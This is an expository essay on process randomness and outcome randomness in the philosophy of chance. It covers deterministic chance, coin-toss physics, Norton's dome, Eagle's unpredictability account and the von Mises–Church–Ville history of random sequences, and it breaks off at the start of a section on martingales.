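# Process randomness and outcome randomness in the philosophy of chance

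## Two things that can be called random

In the philosophy of probability, "random" can describe either a process or its results. A process, such as tossing a coin, is random if its results come about by chance. Results, such as a written record of heads and tails, are random if they follow no pattern. The two usually go together, since a tossed coin nearly always produces a disorderly record, so everyday speech rarely needs to separate them, but statisticians and scientists do. A statistician drawing a random sample has to decide whether the selection must involve real chance or need only be free of bias and pattern. A scientist with irregular data can observe the irregularity but has to infer whether chance produced it.

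Suppose a fair coin is tossed 100 times and lands heads every time. In a second run of 100 tosses, the same coin gives a sequence that begins HTTHTHHHTT and continues with no pattern that anyone can find. Each toss has probability 1/2 of either result, and no toss affects another, so every sequence of 100 results, including these two, has the same probability of 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31.

It is tempting to think that the jumble must have been more probable. Hellman (1981), in *Randomness and Reality*, calls the corresponding thought about an alternating string, 101010..., a fallacy: beforehand, it is as likely as any other. What is far more probable is that some jumble or other will turn up. Only one string consists entirely of heads, while about 10^29 strings contain exactly fifty heads and fifty tails, and most of those look like nothing in particular. So the contrast between the two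 runs has to come from somewhere other than their chances. The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, locates it in the strings: one is orderly, the other is not. (Whether 100 heads should make anyone doubt that the coin is fair is a separate question, about evidence.)

### The two definitions

*Process randomness* is randomness in the way outcomes arise. Eagle defines a process as random if it involves chance, so that some of its possible outcomes have an objective probability strictly between 0 and 1. Philosophers have proposed other accounts, but this is the most common. A sequence of outcomes has *outcome randomness* if it is disorderly and irregular, whatever produced it. Defining "disorderly" exactly takes some mathematics, but the two strings illustrate the idea. "Heads, 100 times" describes the first string completely, while the second seems to have no description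 much shorter than itself.

The first definition needs some care. A good fielder has a small chance of dropping an easy ball, but it sounds odd to call the catch random for that reason. Eagle therefore counts a process as random only if at least some of its outcomes are purely a matter of chance, meaning that probabilistic laws adequately explain them. The catch is partly a matter of chance, but it also depends a good deal on skill.

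Even the stricter definition lets in some processes with very predictable results. If someone rolls two fair dice repeatedly, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else, only about one entry in 36 will be a 1 in the long run, and a gambler who always bets on 0 will nearly always win. Intuitively this seems both random and not random, and Eagle holds that both intuitions are right, about different things. The rolling is a random process, since only the chances explain a particular double six, but the record is almost all zeros, which makes it too orderly to be a random outcome.

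### Four combinations

Since a process may or may not involve chance, and its results may or may not show a pattern, there are four cases.

| | Patternless outcome | Patterned outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance process** | A fair coin, tossed 100 times, gives a jumble | A fair coin, tossed 100 times, gives 100 heads |
| **No chance in the process** | A fixed rule moves a point around a square, and its visits to the left and right halves form a jumble | Someone lays 100 coins on a table, all heads up |

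Only the bottom left case needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* takes it from the mathematics of chaos, where it is called the baker's transformation. The transformation stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, like dough, then cuts off the right half and stacks it on the left to make a square again. We can follow a single point through many rounds of this, writing 0 whenever it lies in the left half and 1 whenever it lies in the right. The starting position determines every later entry, yet for almost every starting position the record is as irregular as a record of coin tosses.

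The table also shows why neither definition contains the other. In the right-hand column, the same string, 100 heads, comes once from tossing and once from careful placing, so studying the string could not settle whether chance produced it. Conversely, the top row shows the same process producing a jumble on one occasion and perfect order on another.

Another argument in the same encyclopedia entry uses a coin that is tossed only once, ever, and lands tails. The coin still had a 1/2 chance of landing heads. That chance cannot be a feature of the outcome "heads", since there was no such outcome. It must belong to the process: the coin's distribution of mass, the manner of the toss and the laws of nature.

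Even if process randomness and outcome randomness have separate definitions, the facts about one could still fix the facts about the other, as the facts about molecules fix the facts about temperature. Eagle explicitly allows for such a reduction, and some philosophers have tried to reduce chance to facts about patternless sequences.

### Other names for the distinction

Eagle's terms are "process randomness" and "product randomness", and much of the literature follows him in saying "product", though "outcome" would do as well. Outside philosophy, the computer scientist Cristian Calude uses the same pair in *Indeterminism and Randomness*. He adds that process randomness has no mathematical formalisation. To certify it, one must rely either on a theory of the process, which may be very hard to test, or on the randomness of the product. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal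 Trading* (2026) uses "process randomness" for the way individual bits arise and depend on their past, and reserves a technical term for the resulting infinite sequence. Confusingly, some authors in the mathematical literature use "process randomness" for a property of sequences, as Calude mentions in a footnote.

Hellman calls the two kinds of randomness "physical" and "mathematical". Physical randomness is roughly indeterminism, the absence of a cause that settles the result, and mathematical randomness is orderlessness. He keeps them apart because order is relative to a language or some other scheme of classification, so what looks simple in one scheme may look complicated in another. He argues that whether a physical event had a determining cause should not depend on "the predilections of one peculiar species of hairless ape". This is a good argument against equating the two, but it leaves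 open whether indeterminism and chance are the same thing.

John Earman, a philosopher of physics, wrote of "randomness" and "disorder" in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage but warns that the terms are slightly misleading. By "disorder" Earman means outcome randomness. His "randomness" differs slightly from process randomness because it depends on whether a sequence mirrors the probabilities of the process that produced it. If a fair coin lands heads 100 times, the process is random in Eagle's sense, but the sequence lacks randomness in Earman's sense because it does not mirror the coin's probabilities.

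### Chance, credence and determinism

*Chance* is objective, physical probability. A radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes about it and whether or not other such atoms exist. *Credence* is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a coin has landed under a cup, the chance that it landed heads is either 1 or 0 because the outcome is settled, but someone who has not looked may reasonably keep a credence of 1/2. Chances therefore change with time. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a walker who enters a labyrinth at eleven and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon starts at 42 per cent, falls to 26 per cent when the walker strays into a region from which the centre is hard to reach, and rises to 78 per cent after some lucky turns. When the walker arrives, the chance becomes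 100 per cent and stays there.

Lewis also gave the usual statement of how the two kinds of probability should fit together, in a norm that he named the *Principal Principle*. Let C be a reasonable person's initial credences, p a proposition about the outcome of a chance process, and E the background evidence. Then

C(p | the chance of p is x, and E) = x.

In words: someone who knows that the chance of p is x should believe p to degree x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* stresses the condition on E, which must be *admissible*: it may bear on p only by way of p's chance. Facts about earlier tosses normally qualify. A trustworthy report of how the coin is going to land does not, and anyone who has one should ignore the chance and believe the report. Applied to the two strings, the principle requires a person who knows that the coin is fair, and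 the tosses independent, to start with the same tiny credence in each. (Philosophers who think that the overall pattern of events fixes the chances have had to amend the principle, but for ordinary cases the amended version gives nearly the same advice.)

Most philosophers also accept that any outcome with a positive chance can happen, so 100 heads in a row from a fair coin counts as a real possibility, however remote.

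*Determinism* is the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the way things go thereafter "is fixed as a matter of natural law", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* puts it. A stricter version applies to theories. A theory is deterministic if any two histories it allows that agree at one moment agree at every moment. *Is "Physical Randomness" Just Indeterminism in Disguise?* (1981) recommends treating theories as the basic case, because people call theories indeterministic but never random, whereas sequences are often random and can be called indeterministic only as shorthand.

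Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict the future, and coin tossing is the standard illustration. Calude observes that a toss is in principle as predictable as the motion of the planets, given the initial conditions. In practice, a minute difference in those conditions changes the result, and no one can measure them with infinite precision. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be chance in a deterministic world, so it is unclear whether coin tossing, the running example here, involves genuine chance. It is customary to treat the fair coin as a chance process for illustration, and a reader who objects can substitute a quantum measurement with two possible results, each of probability 1/2, which has a much stronger claim to being one.

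### The long run

Tosses of a fair coin are *independent and identically distributed*, or IID, which means that no result affects another and the probabilities are the same on every trial. Cards dealt from a pack without replacement are not independent, since each card alters the odds for the next. Tosses of a coin that wears unevenly as it ages are not identically distributed, since the probability of heads changes over time.

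Many results about IID trials are simplest to state for infinite sequences. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, the possible outcomes are all the infinite sequences of ones and zeros. The *fair-coin measure* assigns probability 1/2^n to the set of sequences that begin with any given n digits. A single infinite sequence belongs to one such set for every n, so its probability is at most 1/2^n for every n and must therefore be zero. This is true of the all-heads sequence and of every jumbled one. As with the two strings of 100, the individual probabilities are equal and so do not help distinguish order from disorder.

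An event happens *with probability one*, or "almost surely", if the set of sequences in which it fails has probability zero. It can still fail to happen, because a set of probability zero need not be empty. A fair coin tossed forever shows tails at some point with probability one, but the sequence with no tails is still possible.

The most important fact of this kind is the *law of large numbers*, by which the share of heads tends to 1/2 as IID tosses of a fair coin continue. The probability that the share lies between 40 and 60 per cent is about 0.66 in 10 tosses and about 0.96 in 100. In 1,000 tosses, the probability that it falls outside this range is less than one in a billion. Under the strong form of the law, which concerns infinite sequences, the share of heads among the first N tosses converges to 1/2 with probability one as N grows.

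Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, give a short proof that the share of heads converges to 1/2 with probability one. For any margin ε, the probability that the share lies more than ε away from 1/2 after N tosses is at most e^(-cN) for large N, where c is a positive number that depends on ε. The sum of these probabilities over all N is therefore finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, when the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. So with probability one the share strays beyond the margin only finitely often. The same holds for margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, however small, which is what convergence to 1/2 means.

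The theorem allows for a set of exceptional sequences, of total probability zero, but does not identify them. This gap bears directly on outcome randomness, and Dekkers and Landsman want to know which individual sequences satisfy the law. Even a list of those sequences would not single out the patternless ones, because it would include 101010..., whose share of ones converges to 1/2 although every digit is predictable.

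## What makes a process random

The law of large numbers applies to a coin only if its tosses are independent and identically distributed (IID). This is a condition on the process of tossing, not on the sequence of results, and philosophers disagree about what makes a process random. Some require that its results happen by chance, others that nothing settles them in advance, and others only that nobody can predict them. A quantum measurement, as most physicists understand it, meets all three requirements. An ordinary coin toss probably does not, so whether this most familiar example of a random process is actually random depends on which account is correct.

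### Chance

On Earman's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process is random if it runs "in accord with stochastic or probabilistic laws" and not "wholly capriciously or haphazardly". This excludes a process that might do anything at all, with no probabilities attached to what it does, although people would call it random in everyday English. Eagle narrows the definition further by requiring that probabilistic laws adequately explain the outcomes, which excludes processes where probabilities apply but the outcomes depend mostly on skill.

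This kind of definition is only as clear as the notion of chance it uses. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, collects what philosophers expect of chances. Chances should guide credences, imply possibility and explain observed frequencies, and those frequencies should be evidence for the chances. Many philosophers also expect the chances to be the same in an exact repeat of a trial. In a coin toss, the trial includes more than the coin. A coin biased towards heads would very likely show less bias on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, so the chance of heads is a property of the coin, the toss and the gravitational field together.

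The best candidates for random processes come from quantum mechanics. If a physicist prepares an electron with a definite spin in one direction and then measures its spin at right angles to that direction, each of the two possible results has probability 1/2. On the orthodox interpretation, two electrons in exactly the same state can give different results, and no further information would improve the prediction. But *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that interpretations of quantum mechanics that no experiment can tell apart differ on whether the world is deterministic.

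The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Earman's usage legitimate but "somewhat redundant", since it makes "random process" another name for "chance process". A more serious worry is that few processes may count as random under this definition. Scientists apply "random" to dice, genetic mutations and the mating of fish. If there is no chance in a deterministic world, whether any of these is random depends on unresolved questions in fundamental physics.

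### The argument that chance requires indeterminism

Most philosophers, including Lewis, have assumed that it does, but few have argued for it. Bradley gives the following argument, using a coin as the example.

1. Suppose that in a deterministic world, at noon, a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads on its next toss. It then also has a chance of 1/2 of not landing heads.
2. Whatever has a positive chance is possible given how things stand. That is, in some possible world with the same laws of nature and the same state at noon, it happens.
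3. So there is one such world in which the coin lands heads and another in which it does not.
4. These two worlds have the same laws and agree about everything at noon, but they disagree later.
5. Determinism, by definition, rules that out.

The supposition must therefore be false, and the only chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. The argument depends almost entirely on the link between chance and possibility in the second step. This link is intuitively appealing. If the coin has a chance of landing tails, then surely it could land tails given the same history up to the toss.

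Aidan Lyon, whose view Bradley reports, reaches a similar conclusion from the Principal Principle. Facts about the past and the laws of nature are clearly admissible evidence. In a deterministic world, those facts together entail how the coin will land, so anyone who knew them all should be certain of the result and ignore a supposed chance of 1/2. Nobody does know them all, but Lyon argues that a real chance should still guide the beliefs of someone who did.

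### Defences of deterministic chance

Barry Loewer's defence starts from the view that the laws of nature are whatever statements best combine simplicity with information about the world. He proposes that the best set for a classical world would contain Newton's deterministic equations, the statement that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a probability distribution over the exact initial conditions. Together these imply probabilities such as 1/2 for heads on a coin toss, which Loewer counts as chances because they follow from the laws.

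Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer hold a related view, on which a chance is a number that satisfies the probability calculus, guides credence in the right way and depends in the right way on the pattern of events in the world. Coin tosses have chances in this sense, whatever the particles inside the coin are doing. Jenann Ismael, who also defends such chances, argues that physical theories need something like chance.

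The obvious objection is that only one of the many initial conditions in Loewer's distribution was ever actual. Under determinism, a world that began differently from ours differs from it at every later moment too, so none of the other worlds matches ours exactly up to noon and then has the coin land the other way. Bradley argues that if those worlds are possible relative to ours, the dynamics are not really deterministic, and if they are not possible, the chances are not genuine. The first inference seems hasty, because determinism only constrains worlds that agree at some time, and these never do. But the second is hard to reject without weakening the link between chance and possibility. Loewer can hold that a coin with a chance of tails could have landed tails if the universe had started slightly differently, but not that it could have done so with the past as it was.

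Luke Glynn has a more direct answer, which Bradley develops. Scientists describe the world at different levels, and the laws at one level involve details that are left out at another. Two boxes of gas can have the same temperature and pressure while their molecules are in different places. Likewise, two tosses can be the same in every respect included in an ordinary description (this coin, this person, a vigorous flip) but differ slightly in spin. At the ordinary level, then, the same state sometimes leads to heads and sometimes to tails. That level is indeterministic, and the chance of heads there can be 1/2, even if the underlying mechanics is deterministic.

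On this view, the five-step argument switches levels. The chance of heads implies that heads and tails are both possible given the facts *at the level of the chance*, whereas determinism concerns the complete physical state. What is possible often depends on what we hold fixed. Lewis's example was that he could speak Finnish, since his vocal cords were capable of it, and also could not, since he had never learned the language.

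Opponents reply that whether a world is deterministic depends on its most fundamental laws, and that higher-level probabilities are at best a substitute for chances. Lewis called them "counterfeit" chances. Jonathan Schaffer, who argues against deterministic chance, allows that they play part of the role of chances but argues that fundamental chances play it better. Bradley answers that anyone who says this must give a reason to believe in a fundamental level with a privileged vocabulary, and wonders whether the dispute has become merely verbal. The dispute may be partly verbal, since both sides can agree on all the physical facts about a coin toss. It still matters to anyone who defines random processes by chance, because that definition covers coin tosses only if Glynn or another defender of deterministic chance is right.

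### How coins land

Suppose someone tosses a coin upwards at 2.45 metres per second and catches it at the height it started from. The coin spends half a second in the air. If it spins end over end at 40 turns per second, it makes exactly 20 turns and lands the same way up as it started. At 41 turns per second, it makes 20 and a half turns and lands the other way up. For this throw, every spin rate between 39.5 and 40.5 turns per second lands the coin with its starting side up, every rate between 40.5 and 41.5 lands it with the opposite side up, and so on in alternating bands, each one turn per second wide.

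Ordinary coin tosses vary because people can't control the spin finely enough to repeat a toss exactly. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper that can, and, as Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004) reported, he found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way.

The bands also explain why the results are so close to half and half. If a person's spin rates are spread smoothly between 30 and 50 turns per second, about half of them will fall in bands that give heads, and the exact shape of the spread hardly matters. Henri Poincaré had the general idea in the nineteenth century, and Michael Strevens has since worked it out in detail. When the initial conditions leading to different outcomes are finely mixed, almost any smooth distribution over them yields the same probabilities. Strevens proposes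 that these stable probabilities are the objective chances. They have some claim to the name, since they explain the frequencies and do not depend on anyone's opinion. But the coin still has one particular spin on each toss, and the mixing depends on sorting the results into heads and tails rather than more finely. The mixing is also never perfect. According to Physics Today (2011), the mathematician Joseph Keller proved that an idealised coin, infinitely thin and spinning end over end, becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

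Real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that when a coin's axis of spin moves around, which physicists call precession, the coin spends more of its flight with the starting side facing up and is therefore slightly more likely to land with that side up. They filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera and used the wobble to estimate the probability of landing on the starting side at about 51 per cent.

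Earlier experimenters who tossed coins thousands of times could not test this, mostly because they had not recorded which side was up at the start. John Kerrich, for example, tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. For *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues collected 350,757 tosses from 48 people, who used 44 types of coin. Each person tossed in runs of about 100, choosing the starting side of the first toss at random. They caught the coin by hand, noted which side had landed up, and began the next toss with that side up. The participants filmed themselves throughout.

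The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. If tosses were unbiased and independent, an excess this large would occur less than once in a billion billion such experiments. The coins showed no sign of a bias towards heads, which came up in 50.0 per cent of tosses. The same-side rate ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent across tossers, as one would expect if some people wobble the coin more than others. Leaving out the four most extreme tossers lowered the overall rate only to 50.6 per cent. The bias also shrank with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 tosses, or ten hours, might nearly eliminate it.

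The experiment's one notable weakness is that the tossers knew its purpose. Bartoš and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone steered the results, given the videos and the close match with the predicted 51 per cent, but they accept that only a further study, with its purpose concealed from the tossers, could rule this out.

Even a bias of under one percentage point complicates the claim that *the* chance of heads is 1/2. For someone who cannot see the coin beforehand, the right figure is 0.500. If the coin starts heads up, the figure is about 0.508, though it may be higher or lower for a particular tosser. Given the exact launch, it is 1 or 0. Glynn can accept all of these as chances, each at its own level of description, whereas Schaffer would accept only the last. If each toss begins with the side that landed up last time, the tosses are also not strictly independent, because heads makes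 another heads very slightly more likely.

### Indeterminism, and Norton's dome

Hellman treats physical randomness more simply, as roughly indeterminism. The mathematician Ivar Ekeland similarly wrote that, with a random process, the same experiment performed twice from the same initial conditions may give two different outcomes. If this is right, whether a coin toss is random depends only on whether the coin's past settles how it will land, so we need not ask whether the coin has chances.

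The trouble is that indeterminism and probability can come apart. The philosopher John Norton has an example from classical mechanics, the theory that most people regard as the model of determinism. A ball sits at rest on the very top of a smooth, symmetrical dome. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. Norton chooses the dome's shape so that, in suitable units, Newton's second law becomes

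r″ = √r,

where r″ is the ball's acceleration along the surface. One solution is that r = 0 for ever, so the ball never moves. But for any time T, there is another:

r = 0 up to time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterwards.

Differentiating this solution twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12 after T, which equals the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so the equation holds. It also holds at T, where the force and the acceleration are both zero. The ball can therefore sit still for an hour or a century and then slide off in some direction without anything pushing it.

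This is easier to understand in reverse, with a ball rolled up the dome at exactly the speed needed to reach the top and stop there. On a dome shaped like part of a sphere, the ball would slow down so gradually that it never quite arrived, but on Norton's dome it arrives in a finite time and stays. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so they also allow the reverse motion, in which a ball at rest starts to move.

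The dome is symmetrical, so the ball could be equally likely to move in any direction. Norton argues that there is no comparable way to assign a probability to when it moves, such as within the next five seconds. The laws treat every T alike, but if we give every second of an endless future the same probability, the total is zero or infinite, when it must be one. We could instead stipulate that the ball has, say, a 10 per cent chance of moving in each second that it is still at rest. This is mathematically consistent, and radioactive atoms behave this way, but physics determines an atom's half-life, while nothing about the ball or the dome picks out 10 per cent rather than 20. So the ball may or may not move within five seconds, but neither result has a probability, not even zero.

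One could object that such a dome does not belong in Newtonian physics, perhaps because its curvature is infinite at the top. *Deterministic Theories* (2025) gives this objection some support, arguing that small differences in how we formulate a theory can change whether it is deterministic. However, the dome does not have to be realistic to show that indeterminism and chance are different ideas.

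It is less clear whether the ball's departure is random. It is random by Hellman's standard but merely capricious by Earman's. Ordinary usage may well favour Hellman. In *Randomness is Unpredictability*, Eagle (2005) considers a similar case, a particle that arrives without warning from infinitely far away (Newtonian mechanics sets no limit on speed), and finds it natural to call this completely random. But a statistician could do nothing with this sort of randomness, because probability theory needs probabilities and there are none in the dome case.

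Eagle's main objection to Hellman's view is that it counts too few processes as random. Biologists use the Hardy–Weinberg law to calculate how common each combination of genes will be among offspring, given how common it is among the parents. The law assumes that mating is random, meaning that whether two individuals mate does not depend on the genes in question. Human mating is random with respect to blood group but not height. Some corals and fish come even closer to the ideal because they release eggs and sperm into the sea, where currents mix them. Their mating would be just as random if Newtonian physics were true and the currents were deterministic.

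Similarly, a researcher who samples patients at random for a trial wants their selection to be unconnected with how they will respond to the treatment, and does not need an indeterministic process such as radioactive decay to achieve that. If randomness were indeterminism and quantum mechanics turned out to be deterministic, no sample, mating or coin toss would ever have been random. Hellman's defenders might reply that scientists find it useful to pretend that such processes are indeterministic. Eagle thinks this confuses the content of a theory with our reasons for using it. Classical statistical mechanics idealises a gas, but it attributes random motion to the idealised gas, not motion that is merely convenient to think of as random. This is a strong objection to Hellman, and it also counts against Earman's definition unless deterministic chance exists.

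### Unpredictability

Eagle proposes that randomness is a kind of unpredictability. Henry Kyburg had already suggested in 1974 that randomness is relative to our body of knowledge, and Frigg wrote in 2004 that an event is random, at the most basic level, if there is no way to predict it with certainty. Taken alone, Frigg's definition makes a lottery ticket's failure to win random, even though that outcome is very likely. Eagle develops a stricter definition in stages.

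He begins with a predictor P, who may be a person or a whole scientific community, and a theory T that P accepts. P observes the current state of some system, as finely as P's instruments allow; call this M. A *prediction function* takes M and a length of time, and gives a probability for each state that the system might be in after that time. To make a prediction is to use such a function and adopt its probabilities as one's credences. An event is *unpredictable* for P if the best available function gives it a probability other than 1. It is *random* for P, using T, if it is maximally unpredictable, which Eagle defines as follows:

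Pr(E | M) = Pr(E).

Here Pr(E) is the probability of the event E given the theory alone, and Pr(E | M) is its probability given the theory and the current evidence. If they are equal, observing the system does not help predict E. A process is random if each of its outcomes is random. On this definition, a random event is probabilistically independent of everything that P can observe beforehand, which fits independent coin tosses well. Tomorrow's weather is not random in this sense, because a fine day today makes a fine day tomorrow more likely, but the weather a few months from now may be.

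None of this requires indeterminism. The coin is hard to predict because of measurement error, but the behaviour of some deterministic systems cannot always be calculated even without such error. Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, uses the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. Each step follows from the one before, yet no general procedure can determine, for every machine and starting configuration, whether the machine will ever stop. Eagle adds a more practical limit. A theory may leave out details because including them would take more effort than it is worth, and anyone using the theory then cannot predict whatever depends on those details. Biologists do something like this when they assume random mating and do not try to trace the currents.

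A drawback of Eagle's account is that randomness depends on who is predicting. Eagle concedes that perhaps nothing would be random for a god who knew every detail of the world, and that almost everything would be random for a fungus. Timothy Williamson raised the worry with an everyday example. He asked Eagle whether a chess opponent's moves are random if I regularly play against someone far better than I am and can foresee only the most obvious moves.

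My opponent's moves are plainly not random, and Eagle has several replies. I believe that my opponent is reasoning and planning, so no theory I accept would treat the moves as independent of the position on the board. After the game I can often see what the plan was, but I can never find a plan behind a run of coin tosses, even in hindsight. Eagle also argues that the relevant predictor is normally a community rather than an individual. My opponent and I belong to the same community, and my opponent can predict the moves.

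Once the predictor, the theory and the precision of the observations are specified, whether an event is random is a matter of fact, so Eagle is justified in saying that randomness, though relative, is not a matter of opinion. His appeal to communities is less convincing, because it is hard to reconcile with one of his own examples. In Ronald Fisher's experiment, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and the experimenters give her eight cups in an order that must be random to her. As Eagle stresses, the order need not be random to the experimenters, who have to know it. But she and the experimenters belong to the same community just as much as two chess players do. Eagle can appeal to context and say that the purpose of the test limits what the predictor may know. That seems right, but it means that whether something is random depends partly on the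 purpose of an inquiry, and not just on the abilities of a community.

The coin data raise another difficulty for Eagle's definition. Someone who knows about the bias and sees that a coin is heads up before the toss should raise the probability of heads from 0.500 to about 0.508. Because looking at the coin helps slightly, the toss is not random for that person on a strict reading of the definition. The natural remedy is to require only that the two probabilities be nearly equal, but then someone has to decide how near is near enough, and the answer may well differ between a football captain and a casino.

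In his later chapter on probability and randomness, Eagle still finds it elegant to identify randomness with unpredictability, because no narrower definition covers everything scientists call random. But he grants that his 2005 account, framed in terms of credence, did little to explain how random phenomena justify the probabilities we assign to them. For questions about physical probability, he goes back to defining a random process in terms of chance.

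## What makes a sequence random

Outcome randomness belongs to a sequence however it arose, so a definition of it can't refer to chance in the process. It has to separate jumbles from orderly sequences by their digits alone. Mathematicians have mostly worked with infinite sequences of ones and zeros, and they reached the usual definition by finding out, several times over, what was wrong with an earlier one. The standard throughout is a fair coin. (An unfair one gives too many heads or too many tails to meet it.)

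In *Randomness*, Vitányi credits Pierre-Simon Laplace with the observation that orderly strings are rare among all possible strings. This suggests that the set of random infinite sequences should have probability one under the fair-coin measure. But a great many sets of sequences have probability one, and the difficulty is deciding which of them contains exactly the random sequences.

### Balanced digits

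A random sequence of zeros and ones needs more than a share of ones that converges to 1/2. The sequence 010101... meets that condition, but it never contains the pair 00, while a fair coin produces two tails in a row about a quarter of the time. In 1909 Émile Borel called a sequence *normal* if all blocks of the same length occur with equal limiting frequency, so that each of the four pairs has frequency 1/4, each of the eight triples has frequency 1/8, and so on. He proved that tosses of a fair coin form a normal sequence with probability one.

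Normality is a strong condition. In a normal sequence, any block you choose, say 0110, is followed by a 1 as often as by a 0, so nobody can predict the next digit from the last few. Yet some normal sequences are perfectly predictable. David Champernowne described one in 1933, and its binary version comes from writing out the whole numbers in order, 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111, without the gaps:

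011011100101110111...

Anyone can work out any digit of this sequence from its position, without looking at the other digits. The hundredth digit, for instance, is 1, the last digit of 11001, which is 25 in binary.

### Von Mises and gambling systems

Richard von Mises had proposed a more demanding condition in 1919. He wanted to base all of probability theory on random sequences, and he took his idea of them from casinos, where no system for choosing when to bet has ever beaten the house. A *place selection* is a rule for choosing which tosses to bet on. It may use the toss's position in the sequence and the results of earlier tosses, but not the result of the toss itself. "Bet on every prime-numbered toss" is a place selection, and so is "bet after every run of three heads". Von Mises required that the share of ones tend to 1/2 in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that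 a place selection picks out.

This rules out both 010101... and Champernowne's sequence. A gambler who bets only on the even-numbered places of 010101... gets 111111.... In Champernowne's sequence, they can calculate each digit beforehand and bet only where it is a 1.

Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen report in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that several of von Mises's contemporaries, including Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, suggested a milder version, which would have allowed only selections that wait for a particular block of results and bet on the next toss. This amounts more or less to normality. Von Mises rejected it because an algorithm can construct sequences that satisfy it, and he did not think a predictable sequence could be random.

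If every place selection is allowed, no sequence is random. A place selection can simply be a list of places fixed in advance, such as 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on. In any sequence where half the digits are ones, the places of the ones form such a list, which exists mathematically whether or not anybody knows it. (The list above is the one for Champernowne's sequence.) A gambler who happened to use this list would win every bet, even though the rule does not consult the result of any toss.

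Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, solved this problem after hearing Popper speak on the subject in 1935. He allowed only a *countable* collection of selections, one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whether a selection includes a toss of a fair coin can't depend on the result of that toss, so the selected tosses are also independent tosses of a fair coin. By the law of large numbers, their share of heads tends to 1/2 with probability one, so each selection rules out only a set of sequences with probability zero. Countably many such sets together still have probability zero, so almost every sequence remains. The argument does not work for the collection of all selections, which is uncountable.

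Wald's proposal left open which countable collection to use. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church suggested the *computable* selections, those that an algorithm can carry out. He reasoned that a roulette player needs a way to calculate when to bet, and gains nothing from a system that merely exists as a mathematical function. Each algorithm is a finite text, so there are only countably many algorithms, and Wald's argument applies.

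Under Church's restriction, a list of where a sequence's ones occur counts against the sequence only if an algorithm can produce the list. An algorithm can produce the list exactly when one can produce the sequence itself, so any sequence that a program could print for ever fails, including Champernowne's sequence and the binary digits of π. Almost all sequences are random by this standard, but nobody can exhibit one by giving an algorithm that generates it.

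### Ville's theorem

In 1939 a young French mathematician, Jean Ville, published a theorem that shows why no choice of selections will do. For any countable set of place selections, there is a sequence with both of these properties:

1. The share of ones tends to 1/2 in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that the selections pick out.
2. However far along the sequence we stop, at least half of the digits so far are ones.

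An infinite sequence in which heads never fall behind tails can be random by von Mises's condition, but a fair coin would not produce one. With probability one, the running share of heads in a fair coin's tosses goes above and below 1/2 infinitely often. The chance that heads never fall behind tails is about 8 per cent in 100 tosses and about 0.8 per cent in 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of tosses grows.

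When the set of selections is finite, the sequence is easy to construct. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that Wald had already given the construction, without remarking on its lopsidedness. Suppose there are just two selections, "bet on every toss" and "bet after every 1". Each place in the sequence belongs to one of two groups, depending on whether both selections choose it or only the first. We write the digits one at a time so that the digits in each group, taken by themselves, read 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

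Only "bet on every toss" chooses the first place, since no 1 comes before it, so it gets the first digit of its group, a 1. Both selections choose the second place, which follows a 1. It is the first of the other group, so it gets a 1 as well. The third place also follows a 1 and gets the next digit of that group, a 0. The fourth follows a 0, so it goes back to the first group and gets a 0. Continuing in this way gives

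110011001100...

A gambler who bets after every 1 sees the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and makes no progress. But each group starts with a 1 and alternates, so zeros never outnumber ones in any group, and therefore never do in the whole sequence. With n selections there are up to 2^n groups, one for each combination of selections that might choose a place, and the same reasoning applies.

Infinitely many selections are harder to handle, because the number of possible combinations is then infinite and each might occur only once, which would produce nothing but ones. The selections therefore have to be introduced gradually. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) does this by letting a new selection influence the digits only after the earlier selections have done so often enough. In the resulting sequences, ones never fall behind zeros, yet the two counts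 stay much closer than they would in coin tosses. After n tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically around √n, whereas the paper's method can keep the gap below a multiple of n raised to any positive power, however small, such as n^0.1.

### What martingales add

Von Mises judged a gambling system by the frequency of wins. Ville's alternative was to look at the gambler's money.

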